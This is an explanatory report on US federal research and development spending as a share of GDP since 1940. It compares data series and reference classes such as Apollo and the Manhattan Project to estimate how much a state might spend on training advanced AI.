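# Federal research and development spending as a share of GDP since 1940, and what it implies for state spending on AI

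## What counts as federal research spending and why AI forecasters use it

The United States government has funded research and development (R&D) on a large scale since the Second World War. Economists usually express this spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. That share rose to about 2 percent in 1964 and has since fallen to between 0.6 and 0.7 percent. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) now use this record to estimate how large a share of GDP a government might spend if it decided to fund the most advanced AI itself. To do so, they have to decide which past spending is the right guide.

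The share matters to forecasters because money converts fairly directly into the size of an AI system. Developers train a model on thousands of specialized chips and measure the amount of calculation, known as training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In *How big could an AI Manhattan project get*, Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, considers a national project, started by a government, that pools money and computing hardware to build advanced AI. At the peak of the Apollo moon program, about 0.8 percent of US GDP went to NASA, the space agency. The same share today would be about $244 billion a year. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of cost. Epoch estimates that three years of spending at the Apollo level would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly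 6,000 times its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The size of the training run scales linearly with spending, so a forecaster who uses a share three times too small also gets a training run three times too small.

### From basic research to procurement

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the statistical agency inside the National Science Foundation, sorts R&D into basic research, applied research and experimental development. A hypothetical guided missile illustrates the differences. A chemist who studies how gases burn at extreme temperatures to understand combustion, with no application in view, is doing basic research. A team looking for an alloy that can survive inside a rocket nozzle is doing applied research, because its original investigation has a practical aim. Engineers who use existing knowledge to design something new, then build, fire and redesign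 prototypes, are doing experimental development. This includes the first full-scale demonstration, provided the engineers can realistically expect to refine the design afterwards.

R&D ends at that point, at least under current rules. The center doesn't count preproduction work, such as tooling up the factory, or low-rate initial production, the first small batches that let the Air Force weigh the missile's cost against its benefits. The Air Force then buys finished missiles in quantity, which is procurement.

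However, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to report their spending, narrowed its definition of development in July 2016. Agencies now leave out some late-stage work they could previously include, such as what the Pentagon calls operational systems development. Comparing the 1960s with the present therefore probably overstates the fall a little. Preproduction work in the government's own laboratories came to between $5 billion and $7 billion a year in fiscal 2016 to 2018, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026).

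Developing a missile requires a test stand and perhaps a wind tunnel. Federal statisticians count these separately as research plant, a category that covers buildings, land, large equipment, and sewer lines or housing at remote sites. Small purchases such as personal computers stay within R&D proper. A data center full of AI chips is hard to classify because it could count as research plant, the running cost of an experiment, or ordinary capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets).

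Money for the missile also passes through stages. Congress first grants budget authority, which is legal permission to commit funds. The Air Force then signs a contract, which creates an obligation. Outlays are the Treasury's payments, which may be spread over years for a large contract. Any figure for "spending" in a given year measures one of these stages, even if the person quoting it doesn't say which.

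How the Pentagon classifies its work has a large effect on the national total. The Pentagon accounted for $49.2 billion of the $125.3 billion in federal R&D appropriations in fiscal 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2018), and it uses its own taxonomy for its requests to Congress. Development, which means designing, building and testing new things, also made up most of the total at the 1964 peak. The National Science Board's *Federal obligations for R&D and R&D plant, by type of work* (2018) puts R&D obligations for that fiscal year at $14.2 billion, of which $10.4 billion, or nearly three quarters, was development, $2.6 billion was applied research and $1.3 billion was basic research.

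### Two series and the 1964 peak

Most statements about the historical share come from one of two series. The National Science Foundation's series begins in 1953 and runs by calendar year. The foundation builds it largely from surveys of the companies, universities, government laboratories and nonprofits that do the research and development. OMB's series, which appears in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*, begins in 1949. It records outlays by fiscal year and excludes research plant. The table compares both with two other ways of counting 1964 spending.

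| Count of federal spending, 1964 | Amount | GDP figure | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D that the government funded, from performers' reports, calendar year | $12.8 billion | $684.5 billion | 1.86% |
| Outlays for the conduct of R&D, fiscal year | $13.8 billion | $640.4 billion | 2.2% |
| Obligations for R&D and research plant, fiscal year | $15.3 billion | $640.4 billion | 2.4% |
| R&D that the government performed itself, calendar year | $4.3 billion | $684.5 billion | 0.62% |

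The figure of 1.86 percent is easy to reproduce from data published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* lists $78.4 billion of federal funding for 1964, in 2017 dollars. A companion NCSES table, which compares R&D with GDP for each year from 1953 to 2023, gives a 1964 price index of 0.16277, so the funding was about $12.8 billion in 1964 dollars. Dividing by GDP of $684.5 billion gives 1.86 percent. The NCSES report *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) identifies 1964 as the peak and adds that the government then funded 67 percent of all R&D in the country.

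OMB counts $13,796 million in federal research and development spending for fiscal 1964, which ran from July 1963 to June 1964. Dividing that by OMB's GDP figure, which comes from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Gross Domestic Product and Deflators Used in the Historical Tables*, gives 2.15 percent, which OMB rounds to 2.2.

About half of the gap between 1.86 and 2.15 percent comes from the GDP figure. Dividing OMB's $13.8 billion by the newer GDP of $684.5 billion lowers the share from 2.15 to 2.02 percent. The newer GDP is larger partly because the economy was growing and OMB's year began six months earlier. The rest of the difference comes from revisions to GDP. In July 2013 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, began to count R&D as investment, and so as part of GDP, instead of as an intermediate input. SSTI, a nonprofit that covers technology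 policy, noted at the time that the larger GDP slightly lowers every ratio of R&D to GDP.

The other half of the gap comes from the dollar amounts, probably because agencies and performers report different figures. Timing does not explain it, since OMB's outlays barely changed between fiscal 1964 and fiscal 1965. Agency and performer reports also differed in 2009, for example, when agencies reported $141 billion in R&D obligations and performers reported $127 billion in federal funding. The statistics center says the discrepancy has since become less apparent, after better survey methods and revised definitions.

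Writers use "about 2 percent" for figures from both series. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, quoted in José Luis Ricón's *US Federal R&D spending decline* (Nintil, 2021), write "around 2 percent" in one passage and "nearly 2 percent" in another. The difference between the series matters little for an AI forecast, since moving from 1.86 to 2.2 percent raises the result by less than a fifth. It matters much more for the 1950s. For 1958, the science foundation's series gives 1.45 percent and OMB's gives 0.7. OMB's outlays then double in one year, from $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion, while the funding that performers reported grew far more slowly. The jump seems more likely to reflect a change in what the accounts covered than a sudden doubling of research.

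### Funder and performer

The science foundation's series comes in two versions, one by who funds the research and one by who performs it, and confusing them would be a worse mistake. When the Air Force pays an aircraft company to design a missile, the money counts as federal in the columns by source of funding and as business in the columns by performer. The federal performer column covers only the government's own laboratories and the federally funded R&D centers that companies, universities or nonprofits run for it. In 1964 those laboratories and centers did about a third of the work the government paid for, and businesses did well over half.

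ITIF, a Washington think tank, reported in a 2026 note that the federal government's R&D fell from 0.62 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.28 percent in 2024. These figures cover the R&D the government performed itself, not all the R&D it funded, although the note does not label them that way. The business figures beside them, which rise from 1.9 to 2.6 percent, show this. In 1964 businesses performed R&D worth 1.91 percent of GDP, much of it with federal money, but funded only 0.86 percent. The note draws on an article for SSTI by Conor Gowder, who does label the breakdown "by performer".

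The share of GDP spent on federally funded research and development fell from 1.86 percent in 1964 to about 0.63 percent in 2024. This fall was steeper than the fall in the share for research the government performed itself, and it began from a level three times as high. By coincidence, the performer share for 1964 and the funder share for 2023 are both 0.62 percent, so comparing them could wrongly suggest that nothing had changed in sixty years. The funder share is the right measure for estimating what a state might spend. In the US economy of 2023, the performer peak of 0.62 percent would be about $172 billion a year, and the funder peak of 1.86 percent about $516 billion.

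### The choice of a reference class

Even a perfectly measured peak is useful only if a state AI effort would resemble the spending behind it. Forecasters call the set of past cases they use to predict a new one the reference class. Every case belongs to many classes. An insurer estimating the chance that a 40-year-old mountaineer who has never smoked will die this year could use the death rate for 40-year-olds, mountaineers or people who have never smoked. These rates differ, and nothing about the mountaineer determines which one to use. Narrowing the class to people with all three traits may leave too few for a reliable rate. Philosophers call this difficulty in choosing a class the reference class problem, and it gets worse when there are only a few past cases to begin with.

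The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows why spending can be hard to classify. Its physicists did research, but its factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford made uranium and plutonium on an industrial scale, which looks more like weapons production. It also took place during a total war, in which a state turns much of its economy to fighting. A forecaster could classify the project as research, weapons production or wartime mobilization.

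A state AI effort could fall under any of the same headings. If it were a research program, it would belong with Apollo and the rest of federal R&D. Weapons procurement is the better comparison if the state would mainly be buying large quantities of a known kind of equipment, and would keep buying for as long as a rival seemed to make it necessary. Total war becomes relevant only if leaders came to see AI as a matter of national survival. Epoch AI puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, while the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz gives 37.8 percent for the Second World War in 1944. In the 2023 economy, those shares would be about $110 billion and $10.5 trillion a year, a far larger gap than any disagreement over the 1964 data.

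Even within the research class, a single AI project could still be compared with single programs, which reached 0.4 or 0.8 percent of GDP, or with all federal R&D, which peaked at 1.86 percent. Nintil also questions using the peak, because if the Cold War and the space race were abnormal events, it is unclear which historical figure to use.

### What a share of GDP hides

Dollar amounts from 1964 are of little use on their own, because prices have risen and the economy has grown. Adjusted for inflation alone, that year's $12.8 billion is about $96 billion in 2023 dollars. Adjusted for economic growth as well, it is the $516 billion above. The larger figure is a better measure of the country's willingness to fund research, since it reflects the share of output spent on it. GDP figures also exist for nearly every case a forecaster might want to compare.

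The ratio is a poor guide to what the money bought. Federal R&D funding nearly doubled between 1964 and 2024, from $78.4 billion to $148.2 billion in 2017 dollars, while its share of GDP fell by two thirds. Gowder points out that the ratio also doesn't measure how efficiently the money is spent. The problem is worse for computing, because chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance, so a constant share of GDP buys a larger training run every year.

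A small share of GDP can be a large share of the federal budget. In fiscal 1964, federal R&D was 2.2 percent of GDP and 11.6 percent of federal outlays, according to OMB's table. By fiscal 2005, it had fallen to 1.0 percent of GDP and 4.8 percent of outlays, according to a later edition of the same table from the U.S. Government Publishing Office.

Forecasters can also mistake a project's total cost for its annual cost. Tunguz puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9 percent of GDP, more than twice Epoch's figure, apparently because 0.9 percent of GDP in 1945 was about $2 billion, roughly what the project cost in total, whereas Epoch counts only the most expensive year. A forecaster who treated 0.9 percent as an annual rate and applied it for three years would be assuming about three times the project's total cost.

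## Federal research spending from 1940 to the 1964 peak

Before the Second World War, the federal government did little research, mostly in its own laboratories or on its own land. *Federal R&D Funding* (Rowberg 1998) begins with the Lewis and Clark expedition, which recorded the natural history and inhabitants of newly acquired territory. The government later added farm science, a bureau of standards and public health research, and in 1915 Congress set up the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics to direct work on flight. The First World War led to new research but no major new federal research agency.

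Most of the standard tables start too late to show how the next war changed this. Wright's *Federal obligations for research and development, by agency*, in the reference work *Historical Statistics of the United States*, starts in 1947, and the OMB and National Science Foundation series start later still. A series in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government Gross Investment* (2025) goes back to 1929 but covers only research for national defense. The table shows this series as a share of GDP, using the bureau's GDP figures, and adds OMB's figures for all federal research from the year they begin.

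| Year | Military R&D ($ million) | GDP ($ billion) | Military R&D as share of GDP | All federal R&D, OMB outlays, fiscal year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 36 | 103 | 0.03% | – |
| 1941 | 210 | 129 | 0.16% | – |
| 1942 | 360 | 166 | 0.22% | – |
| 1943 | 721 | 203 | 0.36% | – |
| 1944 | 1,318 | 224 | 0.59% | – |
| 1945 | 1,322 | 228 | 0.58% | – |
| 1946 | 1,226 | 228 | 0.54% | – |
| 1947 | 1,188 | 250 | 0.48% | – |
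| 1948 | 1,301 | 274 | 0.47% | – |
| 1949 | 1,336 | 272 | 0.49% | 940 |
| 1950 | 1,303 | 300 | 0.43% | 1,054 |
| 1951 | 1,503 | 347 | 0.43% | 1,125 |
| 1952 | 1,823 | 367 | 0.50% | 1,495 |

In 1940 the federal government spent $36 million on military research, hardly more than in 1932. Even if it spent twice as much on civilian research, the total would have been only about 0.1 percent of GDP. By 1944 military research spending had grown almost 37-fold.

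These early shares are rough. The bureau began to treat research as investment only in 2013, so it must have reconstructed its figures for the 1940s. The counts also differ. For fiscal 1952, OMB reports $1,495 million for all federal research. Physics Today's *National Science Foundation* (1953) gave the foundation's own figure at the time, $1,839 million, and the obligations listed in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D* total $1,910 million. These figures range from 0.41 to 0.52 percent of GDP.

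OMB's figures are probably too low, since its total for all federal research in 1949 is smaller than the bureau's figure for military research alone. In 1953, the first year in which the organizations doing the research were surveyed, all federal research was about 1.24 times the bureau's military figure. If that ratio also held from 1949 to 1952, the total in those years was between 0.5 and 0.6 percent of GDP, compared with the 0.3 or 0.4 percent in OMB's table.

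### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

The best-known part of the wartime effort was a civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat 2022) describes how it worked. In June 1940, with France close to defeat, a group of scientists led by Vannevar Bush proposed a committee to develop new weapons. Bush was an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington. President Roosevelt approved the plan and funded it from his discretionary budget. The National Defense Research Committee had eight members, no other staff and no precedent to follow.

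The committee decided to contract out its research, which was a radical step at the time. The government paid universities and companies to work on military problems with their own staff and laboratories. Earlier attempts at large-scale federal support had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability, but the approach of war forced a settlement. Within a year the committee had started over 200 contracts on subjects including radar, optics, chemical engineering and atomic fission.

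The committee's work did not extend to engineering or medicine, although disease had killed more American servicemen than battle wounds in nearly every earlier war. In June 1941 Roosevelt therefore folded it into the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development, under Bush. Congress funded the office through ordinary appropriations, and the office could develop devices as well as research them. A medical committee, with about a tenth of the weapons budget, supported work on penicillin and malaria drugs. Each weapons division covered one subject and ran fairly independently. The radar division sent most of its money to a single laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which employed over 4,000 people at its peak. The office itself never had more than 850 full-time paid employees.

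The office spent $6.2 million in fiscal 1940–41, $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million in 1942–43. By the end of fiscal 1945–46 its total was over $536 million, so it spent about $348 million in the last three years. The war ended early in the third of those years. If the office spent nearly all of that money in the first two, its peak spending was about $174 million a year. That is about 0.08 percent of GDP, the same share as in 1942–43, because the economy was growing so quickly. By Tunguz's figure, the war as a whole took 37.8 percent of GDP in 1944, more than 450 times the office's share.

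The office also paid for only a small part of military research, about an eighth of the $3.9 billion total in the bureau's figures for 1941 to 1945. The armed services presumably paid for most of the rest. A forecaster who modeled a state AI effort on the office would estimate spending of about $22 billion a year, scaled to the 2023 economy.

Wartime federal research had an influence out of proportion to its cost. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, find that the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents at the height of the war. This was nearly twice the level at the peak of the Cold War, when federal research took a far larger share of GDP. They also find that by 1970 the places and technologies with the most wartime contracts were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those with none.

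### The Manhattan Project's share of GDP

Work on the atomic bomb began as one of the office's programs, with roughly 100 contracts for research on fission. The work grew too large for the office, and the Army had taken it over by mid-1943.

Epoch AI's figure for the cost of the Manhattan Project, 0.4 percent of GDP, covers only the peak year, while Tunguz's 0.9 percent apparently covers the whole project. If the peak year was 1944, the project spent about $0.9 billion that year, nearly half of its total cost. Dividing the total cost by the combined GDP of 1943, 1944 and 1945 gives an average of about 0.3 percent a year. The peak-year figure and the three-year average are the useful ones for forecasting annual spending, though much of the money went into factories rather than laboratories.

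The bureau's series has no separate line for the bomb, so adding the project's 0.4 percent to the 0.59 percent for military research in 1944 could count some of the money twice.

### Growth before Sputnik

Military research spending fell by only 10 percent between 1945 and 1947, when it was still 33 times its 1940 level. Its share of GDP fell from 0.58 to 0.48 percent, and about half of that decline was due to growth in GDP.

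Roosevelt had asked Bush in November 1944 how the government could apply its wartime experience in peacetime. Bush's report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, reached President Truman in July 1945. It argued that health, economic growth and national security all depended on new scientific knowledge, and that the government had a duty to pay for research and the training of scientists and should do so through a single national foundation. Congress debated how to run such a body until 1950, when it created the National Science Foundation with a narrower role, mainly funding basic research at universities.

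The report had a lasting effect on policy, but the foundation added almost nothing to total spending. Its research outlays were $4 million in fiscal 1954 and $147 million in fiscal 1964, about 1 percent of all federal research that year. Basic research made up only $121 million of the $1.9 billion in obligations for fiscal 1952. The growth came from agencies doing military work. The Pentagon accounted for 79 percent of the total in fiscal 1954 and the Atomic Energy Commission for another 12 percent, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *National Technology Support* (1971), which reprints the foundation's figures for agency spending on R&D and research plant.

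The commission, a civilian agency, took over the bomb project after the war. It developed and maintained nuclear weapons and became the main funder of nuclear and high-energy physics. Its spending on R&D and plant grew from $383 million in fiscal 1954 to $1,505 million in fiscal 1964, from about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of GDP.

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, raised military research spending by 71 percent in three years, from $1.30 billion in 1950 to $2.23 billion in 1953. In OMB's series, research's share of federal outlays fell from 2.5 percent in fiscal 1951 to 2.2 percent in fiscal 1952 because other spending grew faster. When the fighting stopped in 1953, agencies cut their R&D obligations by 8 percent for one year and then raised them past the wartime level.

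From 1953, surveys of the organizations that performed the research give a more reliable total. Federal research spending rose from 0.71 percent of GDP that year to 0.82 percent in 1955, 1.11 percent in 1956 and 1.31 percent in 1957. The dollar amount grew 43 percent between 1955 and 1956. The agencies' own obligations grew 46 percent in fiscal 1956, which suggests that the increase was not an error in the new survey. The timing fits the missile programs. President Eisenhower made the intercontinental ballistic missile a top priority in 1955, and missiles needed years of costly development before the Air Force could buy them in quantity.

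The federal research boom began before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, though people often treat the launch as its start. In National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics data, slightly more than half of the rise in federal research spending as a share of GDP from 1953 to 1964 had happened by the end of 1957. The share reached 1.45 percent in 1958 and 1.86 percent in 1964. Adjusted for inflation, spending grew about 3.8-fold over those eleven years, or roughly 13 percent a year. Growth averaged about 20 percent a year up to 1957 and about 9 percent a year afterwards. GDP grew by 45 percent over the whole period, so the share rose only 2.6-fold.

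### The jump in OMB's series in 1959

In OMB's series, federal R&D outlays doubled in fiscal 1959, rising from 0.7 to 1.3 percent of GDP, so the boom seems to have started with Sputnik. The Department of Defense accounted for $2.8 billion of the $3.2 billion increase, according to the agency breakdown in the Budget for Fiscal Year 2002's *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*.

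Other counts of the same spending make it very unlikely that the Pentagon doubled its research in one year, even amid alarm about Soviet rockets.

| Count | 1958 ($ billion) | 1959 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal R&D, OMB outlays, fiscal year | 3.19 | 6.38 | +100% |
| All federal R&D, agency obligations, fiscal year | 4.57 | 6.69 | +46% |
| All federal R&D and research plant, agency spending, fiscal year | 4.99 | 5.81 | +16% |
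| All federal R&D, from performers' reports, calendar year | 6.98 | 8.19 | +17% |
| Military R&D only, Bureau of Economic Analysis, calendar year | 5.15 | 5.70 | +11% |

Obligations also jumped. Part of that increase may be real, because agencies commit money before they pay it out, and spending in the series that the Aerospace Industries Association reprints rose by 33 percent the following year. But a surge in new contracts cannot explain why outlays immediately doubled in one series and rose by 16 percent in another.

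The levels are more informative than the changes. For fiscal 1952, the foundation's figure for R&D and plant together is $1,816 million. Subtracting the roughly $300 million that agencies committed to research plant that year leaves about $1.5 billion, almost exactly OMB's figure. In fiscal 1953 the foundation's figure jumps to $3,101 million, while OMB's rises only to $1,848 million. The gap stays wide through fiscal 1958. By fiscal 1960 the two agree again, at about $7.2 billion and $7.3 billion excluding plant.

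The simplest explanation is that the foundation widened its count of military research from fiscal 1953 onwards, and that OMB's table uses a similarly wide count only from fiscal 1959. In April 1953, Physics Today reported the foundation's first estimate for that fiscal year as $2,189 million. The later figure is $900 million higher. Agencies are unlikely to have exceeded the estimate by that much in the few months that remained, so most of the difference probably came from a revision.

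The wider count may well have added development work that the Pentagon had paid for from its procurement and military pay accounts, but this is less certain. Development made up $1.9 billion of the $2.1 billion increase in obligations in 1959, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The only footnote in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's version of the budget table is about the Postal Service, so the table doesn't settle the matter either. A change of definition is therefore an inference from the figures, though a strong one.

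Such changes can be large. When OMB narrowed its definition of development in 2016, the fiscal 2017 total for the same agency work was $125.3 billion instead of $155.0 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified*.

The break matters more than the choice of peak for judging how fast a state can expand research. OMB's series suggests that a government can double its research spending in a year. In the surveys of performers, the fastest annual growth was 43 percent, in 1956, and growth in 1959 was 17 percent, close to the average for the period.

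### The composition of the 1964 peak

By 1964 the mix of agencies had changed a great deal. The table shows federal spending on R&D and research plant in millions of dollars, using figures reprinted by the Aerospace Industries Association. NASA's entries for 1954 and 1958 are for the aeronautics committee it absorbed in 1958.

| Agency | Fiscal 1954 | Fiscal 1958 | Fiscal 1961 | Fiscal 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
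| Department of Defense | 2,487 | 3,664 | 6,618 | 7,517 |
| NASA | 90 | 89 | 742 | 4,171 |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 383 | 804 | 1,111 | 1,505 |
| All others | 188 | 434 | 813 | 1,514 |
| Total | 3,148 | 4,991 | 9,284 | 14,707 |

The Pentagon drove the growth until 1961, and NASA did from then until 1964. NASA received 63 percent of the $5.4 billion that the government added in those last three years, and the Pentagon received 17 percent. Health research also grew quickly, from $330 million to $703 million in OMB's accounts, but it was too small to change the total much.

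OMB divides the 2.2 percent peak into 1.2 percent for national defense and 0.9 percent for everything else, with the difference due to rounding. The defense share had already peaked at 1.3 percent in fiscal 1961, so all of the later increase in the federal share was officially nondefense. The nondefense share included the space program, which Rowberg describes as largely a response to Sputnik. A forecaster who read the 0.9 percent as a measure of peacetime scientific ambition would miss the rivalry with the Soviet Union that produced most of it.

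Research also took up an unusually large share of the budget. It made up 11.6 percent of federal outlays in fiscal 1964 and 11.7 percent in fiscal 1965. Including research plant raises the 1964 figure to 12.4 percent, about twice the 6.0 percent of fiscal 1958. The 12.4 and 6.0 percent figures both come from the foundation's count, so the break in OMB's series does not affect the comparison.

### NASA and Apollo

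NASA's spending kept growing for two more years, reaching $5.93 billion on R&D and plant in fiscal 1966. That was 0.76 percent of the average of 1965 and 1966 GDP, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure of about 0.8 percent. The Budget for Fiscal Year 2002 lists about $5.35 billion for the conduct of R&D, and most of the difference was presumably for launch pads, test stands and other plant.

However, the 0.8 percent covers all of NASA's work, including weather satellites, planetary probes and the aeronautics research it had inherited. Apollo's own funding also peaked in 1966, as Rowberg notes, but at a lower level. In fiscal 1961, which was almost over when President Kennedy proposed the moon landing that May, NASA spent about 0.13 percent of GDP. If everything besides Apollo had still taken that share in 1966, Apollo would have accounted for the remaining 0.6 percent or so. That is a rough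 ceiling, and the real figure was probably lower because the other space programs were growing too.

Epoch's comparison with the Apollo program is therefore based on U.S. spending on NASA during the race to the moon. The ceiling of 0.6 percent of GDP is the better starting point for a single project with one goal, and would have been roughly $170 billion a year in 2023.

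## The fall since 1964 and the position in 2026

Federal research spending rose from $78.4 billion in 1964 to $83.1 billion in 1966, in 2017 dollars, but the economy grew faster, so spending slipped from 1.86 to 1.74 percent of GDP. Then, with the moon program past its most expensive years, spending itself fell, and it did not pass its 1966 level again until 1983.

The table gives the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics series by source of funding, alongside business-funded research. Dollar amounts are in billions of 2017 dollars.

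| Year | Federally funded R&D | GDP | Federal share of GDP | Business share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 78.4 | 4,205 | 1.86% | 0.86% |
| 1970 | 74.2 | 5,316 | 1.40% | 0.97% |
| 1975 | 66.7 | 6,061 | 1.10% | 0.94% |
| 1978 | 73.2 | 7,053 | 1.04% | 0.95% |
| 1987 | 110.3 | 9,138 | 1.21% | 1.29% |
| 2000 | 92.5 | 14,096 | 0.66% | 1.81% |
| 2009 | 142.0 | 16,349 | 0.87% | 1.70% |
| 2017 | 122.4 | 19,612 | 0.62% | 1.97% |
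| 2022 | 139.4 | 22,035 | 0.63% | 2.59% |
| 2024 | 148.2 | about 23,400 | 0.63% | 2.54% |

The GDP column comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Its *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D* stops at 2023, so the last row is calculated from other figures. According to the newest NCSES tables, organizations in the United States carried out $792 billion of R&D in 2024, in 2017 dollars, and the federal government paid for $148.2 billion of it, or 18.7 percent. Gowder puts all R&D that year at 3.39 percent of GDP. Federally funded R&D was therefore 0.63 percent of GDP, the same figure that NCSES published in February 2026. In current dollars, the government spent about $186 billion. These numbers are provisional, since 78 percent of the 2024 total is based on what respondents expected to spend.

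### A smaller share of a larger economy

Federal research spending fell as a share of GDP between 1964 and 2024 because the economy grew faster than the spending did. Real GDP grew 5.6-fold, while real federal research spending nearly doubled. If spending had risen only with inflation since 1964, the share in 2024 would have been 0.34 percent.

The government did cut spending in the first decade. From 1964 to 1975, real spending fell by 15 percent while GDP grew by 44 percent. In proportional terms, the cuts account for about 30 percent of the drop in the share over those years, and GDP growth accounts for the rest. By 1975 the share had already fallen more than 60 percent of the way to its present level. From 1994 to 2000, by contrast, real spending stayed between $92 billion and just over $94 billion, but the share still fell from 0.83 to 0.66 percent as GDP grew.

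The share has also risen twice. It went from 1.04 percent in 1978 to 1.21 percent in 1985, and was 1.21 percent again in 1987. Real spending grew by half from 1978 to 1987, and nearly two thirds of the increase went to companies doing federal work.

Federal R&D spending rose from 0.66 percent of GDP in 2000 to 0.87 percent in 2009, but part of the rise may be due to a change in measurement. Real federal R&D spending grew by $11.9 billion in 2008, and research done by businesses made up $10.5 billion of the increase. That year the statistics center introduced a new business survey, which may have picked up contracts that the old one missed. GDP then shrank by 2.6 percent in 2009, which raised the share further. By 2017 the share had fallen to 0.62 percent.

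Neither upswing added much more than a fifth of a percentage point in nine years, whereas the share rose by 1.15 points in the eleven years from 1953 to 1964. Federal R&D spending in 2024, at $148.2 billion, was the largest amount in the series but very nearly the smallest share of GDP since 1953.

### Space, defense and development

About three quarters of the fall was in federal funding for research by businesses, which dropped from 1.06 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.12 percent in 2024. Federal funding for university research rose from about 0.15 to 0.20 percent of GDP.

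The agencies' own figures show which programs shrank. The table compares 1964 spending, as reprinted by the Aerospace Industries Association, with 2024 budget authority from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Both columns include research plant, so the totals are higher than in the funder series.

| Agency | Fiscal 1964 ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Fiscal 2024 ($ billion) | Share of GDP |
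|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 7.5 | 1.10% | 101.3 | 0.35% |
| NASA | 4.2 | 0.61% | 11.0 | 0.04% |
| Atomic Energy Commission, now Department of Energy | 1.5 | 0.22% | 20.7 | 0.07% |
| All others | 1.5 | 0.22% | 69.3 | 0.24% |
| Total | 14.7 | 2.15% | 202.3 | 0.69% |

The Pentagon and NASA together account for about nine tenths of the decline. The Pentagon still receives half of all federal research money, as it did in 1964, so its research spending has fallen in proportion to the total. NASA's share of the total has nearly disappeared. The NASA row slightly exaggerates the drop, because the 1960s count included practically everything the agency did and the modern one leaves out more than half of its budget. But even NASA's entire appropriation for 2026, $24.4 billion, would be only 0.08 percent of 2024 GDP. Health research has taken up much of the share NASA lost, growing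 from about 5 percent of federal R&D in 1964 to 24 percent in fiscal 2024, according to NCSES's *Federal budget authority for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*.

José Luis Ricón found something similar in a 2021 essay for Nintil. Federal research excluding space and defense fell less than twofold as a share of GDP from peak to bottom, while the headline figure fell almost fourfold. He also found that most of the drop was in development. Basic research declined at first, recovered gradually until 2004 and then declined again.

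Newer figures support him on basic research. Agencies committed $1.3 billion to it in fiscal 1964, or 0.19 percent of GDP. For fiscal 2024, NCSES's *Federal budget authority for basic research, by budget function* gives $44.9 billion, or 0.15 percent. Basic research spending has fallen by about a fifth as a share of GDP, compared with two thirds for federal research as a whole.

Ricón left out space and defense because those agencies mostly develop highly specific systems, such as rockets and weapons, which he expects to do less for the rest of the economy. That makes sense for his question of whether the country has neglected the kind of research that drives growth. But it makes less sense for estimating how much a state could spend on one technical goal, because it excludes the missile and space programs, which are the best evidence on that point.

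Ricón sees the peak as a product of abnormal events, so he concludes that being below the historical average is not in itself a reason to raise research funding. He adds that one could also argue that the economy sustained federal research at over 2 percent of GDP and could do so again, perhaps for research on aging or new materials. He thinks this second argument is better. The two are compatible, since spending driven by an abnormal rivalry can still show how much an economy can sustain.

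In the funder series, federal R&D spending was above 1.8 percent of GDP only in 1963 and 1964. The three highest consecutive years, 1963 to 1965, average 1.82 percent. The share was at or above 1.5 percent for eleven years, from 1959 to 1969, and averaged 1.69 percent over that period. For a project lasting about three years, the peak is therefore a fair description of what the government sustained, but 1.7 percent is closer for one lasting a decade.

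### The growth of business research

While federal R&D funding fell as a share of GDP, the business share tripled, to 2.59 percent in 2022. Business funding first exceeded federal funding in 1980, at 1.08 percent of GDP compared with 1.05 percent. By 2022 business paid for 75 percent of the country's R&D, up from 31 percent in 1964, and the federal government paid for 18 percent, down from 67 percent.

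Business funding has dipped slightly since 2022, to 2.54 percent of GDP, but the dip may only reflect a change in reporting. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics explains that in the 2023 survey, some companies stopped reporting expenses that did not meet the definition of R&D.

Growth in business R&D has more than made up for the federal decline. Total U.S. R&D fell from 2.79 percent of GDP in 1964 to 2.07 percent in 1978 and did not pass its 1964 level until 2017. It was 3.39 percent in 2024. Over the ten years to 2024, companies raised their annual R&D spending by $262 billion in 2017 dollars, more than all federal R&D spending, while the federal government raised its own by $25 billion.

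Companies now also depend far less on federal money for their research. In 1964, during the Apollo program, the federal government paid for more than half of the research that businesses carried out. By 2023, its share had fallen to less than 5 percent. A government that wanted to build advanced AI today would be a small customer of firms that already pay for nearly all of their own research.

### Appropriations for 2026

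The survey figures end in 2024, so any estimate for 2026 has to start from budget authority. The president's budget request is only a proposal until Congress enacts an appropriation.

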